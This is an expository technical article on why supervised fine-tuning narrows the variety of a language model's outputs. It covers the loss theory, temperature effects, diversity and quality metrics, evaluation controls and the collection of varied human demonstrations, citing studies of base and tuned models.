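# Keeping the variety of human demonstrations when fine-tuning a language model

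## How fine-tuning on many people's answers produces one manner of answering

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the stage of training in which a language model learns to answer requests by imitating example answers. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage in almost any manner, but it makes a poor assistant because it may well follow a question with more questions, as often happens on web pages. For SFT, the developers collect prompts, pair each with a response worth imitating, and train the base model further on the pairs. Each of these responses is called a demonstration, and its author, the demonstrator, may be a person or another language model.

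When demonstrators are asked to explain inflation, one might write three paragraphs and another bullet points. A model fine-tuned on their pooled answers usually responds in fewer ways than they did, and in fewer ways than the base model could. A mode is a distinct kind of valid response to a prompt, such as an approach, an opinion or a style, and mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on one or a few modes. Mode collapse matters to people who want a range of story ideas or viewpoints, and for later reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce answers the model produces.

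What makes this odd is that the standard training objective, taken at its word, gives no reason to expect it.

### What the loss rewards

A model with parameters $\theta$ gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. The standard SFT loss is cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the demonstrated tokens. For $N$ demonstrations it is

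$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t}).$$

The prompt serves as a fixed prefix and only the response tokens count. Training lowers the loss by making the demonstrated tokens more probable.

Now suppose demonstrator $d$ writes response $y$ with probability $q_d(y \mid x)$ and contributes a share $w_d$ of the data. Pooled training means SFT on all the demonstrations together with no record of who wrote which, so all the model can learn from is the mixture $q(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, q_d(y \mid x)$. For one prompt, the expected loss is

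$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

The first term, the entropy of the mixture, measures how much the demonstrators' answers vary, and training cannot change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model's response distribution equals the mixture and positive otherwise. So with unlimited demonstrations and a flexible enough model, the optimal response distribution is the mixture, with each minority's answers as frequent as they are among the demonstrators.

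If 80% of demonstrators answer in prose and 20% in lists, and the model writes prose with probability $p$, the part of the loss that depends on format is $-0.8\log_2 p - 0.2\log_2(1-p)$. This is smallest at $p = 0.8$, where it equals 0.72 bits. For a model that writes prose 99% of the time, it is 1.34 bits. Collapsing onto the majority format raises the loss this much because the model then gives lists a probability of only 1%.

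Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) provide some practical support for this in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*. They fine-tuned 12 models of 0.6 to 27 billion parameters to produce random numbers from named distributions, so they knew the right spread exactly. One of their two methods was ordinary cross-entropy on sampled answers, with 16 fresh draws per prompt in each of two passes. On 12 families of distributions held out of training, both methods cut the distance between the model's samples and the target by a median factor of two to four. Some models got worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic. The results may not carry over to essays, which are much longer than numbers and whose true distribution nobody can write down.

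*Learning to vary* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-2 and Mistral-7B-IT on the next words that people chose for a passage moved both models closer to the human spread of choices. When the training target was only the majority's word, the improvements came in contexts where people mostly agree.

### Why practice falls short

The result above assumes a great many demonstrations from the right people, and sampling that doesn't change the learned probabilities. Ordinary SFT meets none of these conditions very well.

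Most datasets have only one response for each prompt. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, call this problem a lottery because the model sees only the mode that the single demonstration happens to show for that prompt. Chun and Russakovsky (2026), in *Multiplicity is an Inevitable and Inherent Challenge in Multimodal Learning*, describe the mechanism for models that take images as well as text. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of the recorded response lowers the probability of valid responses that nobody recorded. They expect the resulting distribution to be under-dispersed.

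A model can still learn the right mixture from single responses. If 1,000 prompts come with one answer each, roughly 800 in prose and 200 in lists, a model that treats the prompts alike will learn the 80/20 split. Amin and colleagues make a related point about large repetitive corpora, where two wordings of the same question about today's weather amount to one prompt with two responses. The problem arises when the model can tell the prompts apart and has the capacity to remember each one. For a prompt with a single recorded response, the training loss is lowest when that response has probability one. Training therefore pushes the model towards always using prose for 800 of the prompts and always using lists for the other 200. Across all the prompts, the output still looks like 80/20, but someone who asks the same question ten times gets the same format every time.

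Repeated passes over a small dataset push the model towards one manner of answering, since the second pass trains it again on sentences that the first pass already trained it to reproduce. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, fine-tuned for only one pass because earlier evidence indicated that further passes reduce the diversity of a model's output. They still found considerable narrowing, so repetition cannot be the only cause.

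A larger part of the narrowing probably comes from the demonstrators themselves, since a model that perfectly imitates a narrow group will also be narrow. Alpaca, a popular set of about 52,000 instructions with responses, was generated automatically, so its size is little indication of how many manners of answering it contains. Filtering for quality can narrow the range further, because keeping only the top-scoring response to each prompt removes any manner that the scorer scores lower, along with the bad answers.

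Springer and colleagues tested the effect of narrow data using a synthetic collection of short stories labelled by topic and by persona. They cut it into training sets of about 200,000 stories each. One series of sets was limited to 5, 14 or 48 topics, and the other to 8, 12 or 23 personas. After standard SFT, models trained on more varied sets wrote more varied stories. Because the sets were equal in size, this difference cannot be explained by the narrow sets having fewer examples.

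They also found that, across different training settings, the models that fitted held-out fine-tuning data best produced the least varied stories, and that adding more fine-tuning examples reduced variety further. This suggests that in these runs the models were successfully learning a dataset less varied than the base model's output, because a better fit should have increased variety if the narrowing came mainly from a failure to learn the mixture. The models were small (2.5 billion parameters at most) and this part of the evidence is a correlation, but it is a reason to doubt that collecting more of the same data would fix the problem.

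*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) gives two further causes, one of which is the neglect of rare patterns. A small curated dataset has some dominant patterns and many rare ones, and a short training run can fit the dominant ones while barely learning the rest. A model that fully minimised cross-entropy would produce rare patterns as often as they appear in the data, but SFT usually stops well short of that point.

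The other cause is forgetting. Suppose the base model rates twenty words as plausible at some point in a sentence and the demonstration contains one of them. The update makes the other nineteen less likely, although no demonstrator rejected them. Many such updates can make the model lose alternatives that it learned from far more text than the fine-tuning set contains. The evidence for both causes is indirect. Klypa and Cherednichenko tried one loss function that gives more weight to poorly predicted tokens and another designed to limit forgetting, and each produced more varied output than cross-entropy. These results fit their explanation, but they would also fit if both losses simply leave the model less confident.

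Then there is the sampling. Developers often run a finished model at a temperature below 1, which favours likely tokens, because the answers become more reliable. With temperature $T$, the probability of each option $k$ changes to

$$p_T(k) = \frac{p(k)^{1/T}}{\sum_j p(j)^{1/T}}.$$

If a pooled model has learned the 80/20 demonstrators perfectly and chooses its format with a single token, sampling at temperature 0.5 squares each probability. The 0.8 for prose becomes 0.64 and the 0.2 for lists becomes 0.04, so after rescaling the model writes prose about 94% of the time and lists about 6%. At temperature 0.7 the figures are roughly 88% and 12%. As the temperature approaches zero, the lists disappear. Real formats unfold over many tokens and the sharpening applies at each one, so the actual shift could be larger or smaller.

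Nucleus sampling can have a similar effect. It keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach some threshold, often 0.9. At that threshold, an 80/20 split in favor of prose is unchanged because prose alone falls short of 0.9, but with a 92/8 split every answer comes out as prose.

This last kind of narrowing is the easiest to undo, because the model itself hasn't changed and the temperature can be set back to 1. Raising the temperature above 1 is a less promising fix for the other kinds. When Springer and colleagues raised the temperature of their ordinary SFT models, judged quality fell, and past a certain point the stories stopped getting more varied.

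### Base models and tuned models compared

Klypa and Cherednichenko compare models before and after SFT most directly. They fine-tuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca for a single pass, then sampled ten responses per prompt at temperature 1.0 with a nucleus threshold of 0.9. In one test the models finished 100 stories from their first four sentences, and in the other they answered 129 short everyday requests. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores the overlap of words and phrases among responses to the same prompt from 0 to 100, so a lower score means more varied wording. A separate language model graded quality from 0 to 5. After fine-tuning, both overlap and quality were higher in nearly every case.

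| Model | Stories: overlap, base → SFT | Stories: quality | Requests: overlap, base → SFT | Requests: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 11.4 → 22.5 | 3.9 → 4.8 | 12.7 → 44.5 | 3.8 → 4.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 12.3 → 24.5 | 3.7 → 4.8 | 13.9 → 45.0 | 3.8 → 4.3 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.3 → 23.8 | 2.9 → 3.7 | 8.4 → 35.9 | 2.6 → 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 → 22.6 | 3.5 → 4.7 | 12.2 → 44.5 | 3.5 → 4.2 |
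| Qwen-3-8B | 24.9 → 22.3 | 2.9 → 4.6 | 31.5 → 44.9 | 3.8 → 4.1 |
| Phi-4-14B | 13.8 → 24.8 | 3.4 → 4.8 | 17.6 → 46.6 | 3.9 → 4.2 |

The exception is Qwen-3-8B on stories, where overlap fell slightly. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute this to training the model had received before they got it. It kept reasoning step by step even without an instruction to do so, which makes its "base" row a doubtful baseline. The first three rows are the cleanest because those models had only been pretrained. In those rows, overlap roughly doubled on stories and more than tripled on requests.

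After ordinary SFT, Mistral-12B repeated itself when asked ten times for a funny joke. Four of its ten answers were versions of a joke about a chicken at a séance, and three were copies of the one about scientists not trusting atoms.

Part of the base models' advantage comes from their lower quality, since incoherent texts share few phrases with one another. Self-BLEU also measures only wording, and a model can vary its wording while telling the same story. Still, the direction of the result seems solid. It held for a second fine-tuning dataset on nearly all the models. The high overlap also persisted when responses ran to 512 tokens instead of 64, and in a Llama model tuned without the memory-saving compression used in the main runs.

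Springer and colleagues studied how variety in the meaning of models' answers changes with model size. They compared published base models with their officially released instruction-tuned versions, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 series and from 1 to 70 billion in Llama 3. Each model wrote many stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model gave each story a one-word label for each of eight attributes, such as genre, location and the main character's name, and the researchers measured variety as the average entropy of those labels. As model size increased, the base models' stories became more varied and the tuned models' stories became less varied, so the gap between them widened.

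Prompting did not close the gap. The tuned models still produced less variety than the base models when Springer and colleagues had them brainstorm before writing, and when they asked for up to 32 different stories in one conversation. The second method produced the only exception to the size trend, with the Llama models' variety staying roughly level as the models grew.

The released models had also gone through preference training, in which a model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. That stage can also narrow output, so these models don't show the effect of SFT alone. To test SFT separately, Springer and colleagues trained smaller models from scratch and then fine-tuned them on 939,344 examples. At 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters, the base models scored 8.24, 8.47 and 8.56 on the same story measure, and after SFT they scored 6.86, 6.64 and 6.88. The drop is large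 at every size, but these figures are less convincing evidence that it grows with size (1.38, then 1.83, then 1.68). The claim that bigger models narrow more therefore rests mainly on the released models, which had the extra training.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree." With eight samples per prompt at a requested temperature of 1.0, "oak" made up 95% of the answers to that prompt. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. As a group, the models gave more concentrated answers than people did in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had human data.

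For three openly published training pipelines, Parikh also scored the model after each stage. The score is the average surprise of a model's answers, in bits, judged against the answers of all the other models. SFT produced the largest move towards the common answer, and later stages changed little. OLMo 3.1 32B went from 5.88 bits as a base model to 2.44 after SFT, which means its typical answer became about eleven times as likely to be one that other models give. The score measures agreement between models, which is related to a lack of variety within one model but is not the same. Parikh notes that earlier work by Liu, which measured variety within one model, attributed most of the narrowing to the preference stage. SFT clearly contributes to the narrowing, but how much each of the two stages contributes is unsettled.

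### Three aims that go by the name of diversity

Someone who complains that a tuned model lacks variety may mean any of three things. Each calls for a different distribution of responses, so a remedy has to be judged by the aim it serves.

One aim is to reproduce the spread of the demonstrators' answers. In the running example, the model should write prose 80% of the time and lists 20% of the time, and 60/40 would be as much an error as 97/3. Cross-entropy rewards this match, so the natural check is the reference loss, which is the cross-entropy on demonstrations held back from training. A lower reference loss means a closer fit to the demonstrators' distribution. The aim makes most sense when the demonstrators are a sample of a population the model should reflect. If they are forty contractors working from one style guide, reproducing their spread is of little use.

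Another is to keep the base model's spread while adopting the demonstrators' competence. Springer and colleagues state this aim precisely. Write $z$ for what a response is about or how it approaches the prompt. The demonstrators' distribution then splits into a choice of $z$ and a way of carrying it out:

$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_z q(z \mid x)\, q(y \mid z, x).$$

Standard SFT copies both the demonstrators' choice of approach, $q(z \mid x)$, and their way of answering once the approach is chosen, $q(y \mid z, x)$. The proposed target keeps the second but replaces the first with the base model's own distribution over approaches. Suppose the base model would have chosen prose 50% of the time, a list 30% and an imagined interview 20%. The fine-tuned model should keep those proportions and write each kind as well as a good demonstrator would. Judged by the reference loss, that would count as a failure.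 It is also unclear how much of the base model's variety is worth keeping, because its habits come from whatever text its developers gathered, and fine-tuning is partly meant to remove some of them, perhaps including the imagined interviews.

The remaining aim is to raise entropy, the unpredictability of the output, without targeting a particular distribution. Sampling the perfect pooled model at temperature 2 turns an 80/20 split between prose and lists into about 67/33. An even split raises the entropy of the choice from 0.72 bits to 1 bit, and it raises the loss measured against the demonstrators by the same amount. This is fine for someone who samples sixteen attempts at a mathematics problem and needs one of them to be right, because the attempts don't have to match anybody's habits. But for someone using the model to estimate how a population would answer, the even split is wrong, even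 though a diversity score would rank it above an accurate copy of the 80/20 split.

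## Measuring variety and quality before and after training

To find out whether a remedy preserves variety, a researcher needs to compare three models: the base model, a version of it after standard SFT, and a version after the modified training. The researcher gives all three the same open-ended prompts, samples many responses to each prompt at several temperatures, and scores the responses for variety and quality. Comparing the base model with the standard SFT model shows how much of the original variety ordinary training removes.

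Measuring variety requires prompts that people would answer differently. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 such prompts for *NoveltyBench*. Some ask for a random choice ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), some for a fact with many right answers, and the rest for creative writing or an opinion. They took 1,000 more from real conversations with ChatGPT, using GPT-4o to pick out requests with several valid answers. GPT-4o's choices matched their own labels on 85 of the 100 prompts they checked.

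Variety scores should be computed within each prompt and then averaged across prompts. The model from the previous section that memorised prose for 800 prompts and lists for 200 has a pooled entropy of 0.72 bits, the same as its demonstrators, but its entropy on any single prompt is zero.

The number of responses sampled per prompt also matters. Ten is a common choice, but if a model writes prose 80% of the time, the share of prose in ten responses has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Distinguishing that model from one that writes prose 72.5% of the time takes more than 100 responses on a single prompt. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise, but small samples also make entropy look too low, so every model should get the same number of responses.

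### Scores for tokens, wording and meaning

Token entropy is the cheapest score, because it comes straight from the model's own probabilities. At step $t$ of a response the entropy over possible next tokens $v$ is

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log_2 p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and token entropy is the average of this over steps and responses. It is a poor guide to the number of modes. A model that wavers between "big" and "large" in every sentence has high token entropy and may have only one idea. Or suppose that the first token of a 200-token response settles the format, 80/20, and every later token is nearly certain. The average is then about 0.004 bits, barely above that of a model that always writes prose.

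Self-BLEU, the overlap score from the previous section, compares the short word sequences in each response with those in all the others. The score gets worse as the number of responses grows, because each response has more others to overlap with.

Distinct-$n$ is a related score, the number of different $n$-word sequences divided by the total number, and it falls as texts get longer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives a version that adjusts for this, called expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD). If the responses contain $C$ sequences, $U$ of them different, and $V$ sequences are possible, then

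$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left(1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right)}.$$

The denominator is the number of different sequences that $C$ random draws would produce on average.

Pairwise embedding distance is an attempt to get at semantic diversity, the variation in what responses mean. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For $K$ responses with vectors $\mathbf{e}_1, \dots, \mathbf{e}_K$, the score is

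$$D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - \cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j)\right).$$

Training can make a model's wording more varied and its meaning less varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured both kinds of variety for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models. On story prompts, EAD, which measures variety in wording, rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished reasoning model, while embedding distance, which measures variety in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who measured only wording would have concluded that training made the stories more varied.

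Embedding distances are hard to interpret on their own. In "Artificial Hivemind" (2025), Jiang and colleagues treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign that responses had converged, noting that responses to unrelated prompts score only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in "How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?" (2026) that this comparison is far too easy to pass. They measured pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers grouped responses by idea. Jiang's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the stricter test still showed some convergence. A difference between two models on the same prompts is much better evidence than any fixed threshold, but a model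 can still raise its variety score by giving off-topic responses.

### Counting ideas

Springer and colleagues measured the variety of their stories by the entropy of a judge model's labels. This entropy is easier to interpret as an effective number of modes, which is the number of equally common labels that would have the same entropy. An 80/20 split has an entropy of about 0.72 bits, so its effective number of modes is $2^{0.72}$, or about 1.65.

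Even entropy can hide a dominant answer. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and found an effective number of 6.23 comparisons, although 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. Much of the apparent variety came from responses that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that offered only one, the effective number was 1.86, and 85.1% compared time to a river. A report of entropy should therefore include the share of the most common label. Entropy also depends on how specific the judge's categories are, so "animal story" and "story about a lost dog" give different entropies for the same texts.

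NoveltyBench counts answers that would be useful to someone who has already seen the others. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of responses by this standard and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier compares each new response with a random member of every existing group. The response joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none match. The score $\text{distinct}_k$ is the number of groups among $k$ responses.

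A second score brings in quality. Let $u_i$ be the quality of response $i$, from 1 to 10, and let $n_i$ be 1 if the response starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The score is a weighted average in which later responses count for less:

$$U_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} n_i u_i\, p^{i-1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} p^{i-1}}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the user asks for another response, which is 0.8 in the benchmark. Repeated answers score zero. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.2, while one that gives ten different mediocre answers, each worth 5, scores 5.

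Among the 20 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct answers out of ten, GPT-4o 2.88, and the small Llama-3.2-1B 6.74. But GPT-4o scored higher than Llama-3.2-1B on utility, 3.27 to 2.81. The models are old now, but this reversal is a good reason not to report a count of distinct answers by itself.

The benchmark's classifier is 79% accurate on 100 held-out pairs according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix, so it could group many responses wrongly. Utility also depends on the order of the samples, even though they are independent. A model that gives two different perfect answers scores 4.0 if the second answer first appears in the second sample and 2.5 if it first appears in the tenth. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) objects to this penalty on later responses and proposes measuring how much of the space of valid answers a set of responses covers,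 regardless of order.

### Why higher entropy can mean a worse copy

None of these scores shows whether a model has reproduced its demonstrators' spread. For that, the comparison has to include the demonstrators' own shares. Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between two distributions,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z |p(z) - q(z)|,$$

which is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one into the other. For demonstrators who write prose 80% of the time and lists 20%:

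| Model's split, prose/lists | Entropy (bits) | Total variation from 80/20 | Loss on the choice of format (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 72.5/27.5 | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.74 |
| 87.5/12.5 | 0.54 | 0.075 | 0.75 |
| 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 20/80 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 1.92 |

Entropy ranks the 72.5/27.5 model above the exact copy and gives the model with the proportions reversed the same score as the exact copy. Total variation ranks all the models correctly, but requires someone to sort the responses into modes. It works equally well when the aim is to keep the base model's spread, using the base model's shares instead of the demonstrators'.

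Reference loss, the cross-entropy on held-out demonstrations, does not require this sorting. It is the most direct test of imitation because it covers every feature of the text at once, but for the same reason a small improvement in vocabulary can hide a large error in the proportions. The 72.5/27.5 model's loss is only 0.02 bits higher than the exact copy's, while the wording of a whole response can add hundreds of bits. Reference loss also measures the model at temperature 1, even if users get responses sampled at a different temperature.

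Reference coverage measures how much of the human range a model reaches at all. A common version, usually called recall, embeds both human and generated texts and draws a sphere around each generated text that extends to its $k$-th nearest generated neighbour. Coverage is the share of human texts inside at least one sphere. Swapping the roles gives precision, the share of generated texts that fall within the human range, which researchers often use to measure quality. Coverage doesn't measure frequency, so a model that writes lists 2% of the time could score as well as one that writes them 20% of the time. A few bizarre outputs can also inflate the score, because an isolated generated text gets a large sphere.

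### Counting only acceptable answers

For tasks with checkable answers, pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. With $n$ samples for a problem, $c$ of them correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Two models that are each right half the time can differ widely in pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. If one has an even chance on every problem, its pass@16 is nearly 100%. If the other always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@16 is 50%. This difference reflects a kind of variety, but pass@k also rises when a model gets better, so Klypa and Cherednichenko report the mean success rate beside it. Pass@k can also stay almost the same when accuracy changes a lot. On the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Karouzos and colleagues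 found that the base model was right 56% of the time and the reasoning model 93%, yet all their models had a pass@16 between 94% and 97%. Nor does pass@k measure variety of method, since sixteen correct solutions could all use the same one.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue for applying the same idea to open-ended work, because random tokens are very diverse but useless. They gave models 108 programming tasks that specified the input but left the purpose open, and sampled 32 programs for each task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error, and two programs counted as the same if they produced the same outputs. Their "effective semantic diversity" is the number of different valid programs divided by 32. For 100 creative-writing prompts, which have no such test, a language model rated quality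 and similarity, and the score for a pair of stories was the product of their two quality scores and their dissimilarity.

Counting quality reverses the result for SFT. On the stories, judged dissimilarity fell by 2.6 standard deviations from base to SFT models, but diversity rose by 1.7 when quality was counted, because the base models no longer got credit for low-quality text. Models with preference training scored higher still on this second measure.

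The narrowing was real. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, the preference-tuned models duplicated themselves more than the SFT models did. They still came out ahead on the combined score because far more of their programs ran, and one number can't separate these two effects. The main comparisons on code used a pairwise version of the score that, as defined, also counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote the same working program 16 times and 16 programs that crashed would score 0.52, against 0.03 on the simple count. The score for stories doesn't have this flaw, so that result is more convincing.

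Reporting the parts separately is safer. Karouzos and colleagues compute embedding distance over all the responses, then over only the correct ones. On IFEval, a test of following explicit formatting instructions, 83% of the lost variety was also missing among the correct responses, so the model had in fact narrowed. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the figure was 38%, and most of the loss came from wrong answers disappearing.

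### Fifty human stories for each prompt

*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) uses an unusually good human baseline. It comes from a 2018 dataset of stories that people wrote in reply to premises posted on a Reddit forum, before language models were writing such stories. The researchers kept the 53 suitable premises with at least 50 replies, and the first 50 usable stories for each, 2,650 in all.

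The study compared base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, sampling 50 stories of up to 500 tokens per premise at temperature 1 with a nucleus threshold of 0.95. The base models often failed to produce a story when given only the premise, so each sample began with the first 20 tokens of a different human story. The tuned models wrote from the same plain text as the base models in one condition and from a chat-style request in the other.

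Their main score within each premise was the Vendi Score, which estimates an effective number of different texts from the similarities between them, without any labels. To compute it for $N$ texts, one divides the table of their pairwise similarities by $N$ and finds the eigenvalues of the result, $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$, which add up to one. Treating these as probabilities gives an entropy $H$, and the score is

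$$e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} \lambda_j \ln \lambda_j.$$

The score is 1 when all the texts are identical and $N$ when every pair of texts has zero similarity.

For all five models, the tuned version's stories varied less within each premise than the base version's, in both wording and meaning ($p < .001$). Across premises, the tuned models' stories covered less of the human range, though more of them fell inside it. This pattern is harder to dismiss than a drop in Vendi Score alone, because the parts of the range they missed contained stories that people had written. The chat-style request reduced variety further in almost every comparison.

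For the two OLMo families, which have public checkpoints, both SFT and the preference stage reduced variety, and the preference stage reduced it more. Parikh, using a score for agreement between models, had found a larger effect from SFT in OLMo 3.1. The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because the human openings gave every model some variety, which probably made the tuned models look less narrow than they are. The base models may also have trained on these same stories, since the dataset is public.

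### What the chat template takes away

Instruction-tuned models normally receive a request inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's turn begins. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, tested whether the template itself reduces variety. They took five tuned models and nine tasks and gave each model the same instructions with the full template or as plain text. For six of the tasks they sampled ten responses to each of 512 prompts, at temperature 1 with a nucleus threshold of 0.9. The mean embedding distances for three of these were:

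| Model | Questions (ELI5), template → plain | Story premises (WritingPrompts) | Short stories (ROCStory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.14 → 0.21 | 0.33 → 0.42 | 0.19 → 0.38 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.52 → 0.62 | 0.39 → 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.12 → 0.24 | 0.31 → 0.43 | 0.18 → 0.37 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.19 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.48 | 0.21 → 0.47 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.15 → 0.21 | 0.36 → 0.46 | 0.26 → 0.37 |

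Plain text gave more variety in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The Tulu model is the most relevant here because it had no training after SFT. The other three tasks used label entropy, and those values are hard to interpret because the definition normalises them to at most 1, but many are between 2 and 5.

Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones recovered little of the variety, and even the words "user" and "assistant" alone made the output less varied than plain text did. Token entropy over the first 50 steps was also lower with the template.

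Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the template, then tested the model with and without it. Dropping the template increased variety, raising embedding distance on story premises from 0.42 to 0.55, but accuracy fell from 39% to 24% on GSM8K and from 31% to 16% on IFEval. Some of the added variety may therefore come from responses that stray from the task.

Training a second copy without a template gave a better balance of variety and accuracy, with a distance of 0.53 and accuracies of 44% and 31%. The researchers say this copy matches the variety of the plain prompt. That holds for the story premises but not for ROCStory, where the copy reached only 0.40, compared with 0.47 for the plain prompt and 0.36 with the template. Its score on writing code also dropped, from 16% to 13%.

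### What a claim of improvement has to rule out

Comparing a standard SFT model with a modified one is therefore worth little unless both get the same template. A base model usually can't use a template, so a fair comparison with it also requires running the tuned models on a plain prompt, as *Mind the Gap* does.

The most important control is a temperature sweep of the standard SFT model. The researcher samples it at several temperatures, such as 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and plots quality against variety. If a modified model falls on the resulting curve, changing the standard model's temperature would have achieved the same result. In the running example, sampling the exact copy at a temperature of 1.43 turns 80/20 into 72.5/27.5, so a new loss function that produced that split would be no improvement over raising the temperature. To be an improvement, the modified model has to offer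 more variety at the same quality, or better quality at the same variety.

Ideally, an evaluation tests each method across a range of sampling settings, such as temperature, because one method can beat another at one setting and lose to it at the next. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) compares methods by their whole diversity-quality curves, for each pairing of 11 diversity scores with 2 quality scores. If the aim is to match the demonstrators, the result at temperature 1 needs separate attention, because sampling at that temperature draws from the distribution the model learned.

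Response length alone can change the scores. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) warns that widely used diversity scores consistently favour shorter passages, so a method that merely shortens responses can appear to increase variety. Length-adjusted scores such as EAD help when measuring variety of wording, but no reliable adjustment exists for a judge model's verdicts. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) therefore controls length during training, with a penalty that keeps the average close to that of the comparison model. This may suppress some legitimate variety, since people write answers of different lengths.

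Quality scores usually come from a judge model and are cruder than they look. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) compared one judge's scores with the average of 25 human raters. The correlation was only 0.28, although 84% of the judge's scores were within one point of the rounded human average. The judge was much safer as a filter for invalid answers, discarding 0.25% of the responses that people had rated as good. A judge like this can therefore remove broken text before anyone counts modes, but a small difference in its average score is weak evidence that training preserved quality.

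Human responses are the hardest control to get. Schaeffer and colleagues crowdsourced some but decided not to use them, because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Zhang and colleagues wrote their own, eight for each of the 100 prompts. Although eight people at one institution are a narrow group, their answers were more varied than those of most of the models. If the aim is to reproduce the variety among demonstrators, the best comparison is with several held-out responses to the same prompt from the same pool of demonstrators, which a dataset with one response per prompt cannot provide.

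## Collecting demonstrations from deliberately varied people and models

The standard loss trains a model to reproduce the mixture of answers in its training data, so the most direct way to get varied output is to collect varied answers. Whoever commissions the demonstrations must decide whom to recruit, how many items each person may write, how strict a style guide to impose, whether writers may use AI tools, and whether to record who wrote what. The teams behind the well-known open datasets mostly made these decisions for other reasons, such as covering more languages, and rarely checked how they affected the variety of a trained model's output.

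### Whether variety in the data reaches the model

The clearest evidence that it does comes from the experiment described earlier, in which Springer and colleagues varied the range of topics or personas in training sets of about 200,000 stories. The stories came from SimpleStories, a collection of 2 million that GPT-4o-mini wrote. Each set drew evenly on its $n$ allowed topics or personas, so the entropy of the data was $\log_2 n$ bits.

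| Attribute | Allowed values | Entropy of the data (bits) | Stories per value (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 5 | 2.32 | 40,000 |
| Topic | 14 | 3.81 | 14,300 |
| Topic | 48 | 5.58 | 4,200 |
| Persona | 8 | 3.00 | 25,000 |
| Persona | 12 | 3.58 | 16,700 |
| Persona | 23 | 4.52 | 8,700 |

Each longer list included the shorter ones. The five topics were space exploration, gardens, talking animals, treasure hunts and hidden treasures, and the list of 48 added topics such as dinosaurs, sibling rivalry and pirates. The personas included "a father", "a pedant" and "the oppressed".

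The researchers fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on each set, sampled stories at temperature 1, and had a judge model label the topic and persona of every story. With standard SFT, the entropy of the output followed the entropy of the data in both series. (Annotation-anchored training, their own method, made the output much less dependent on the data.)

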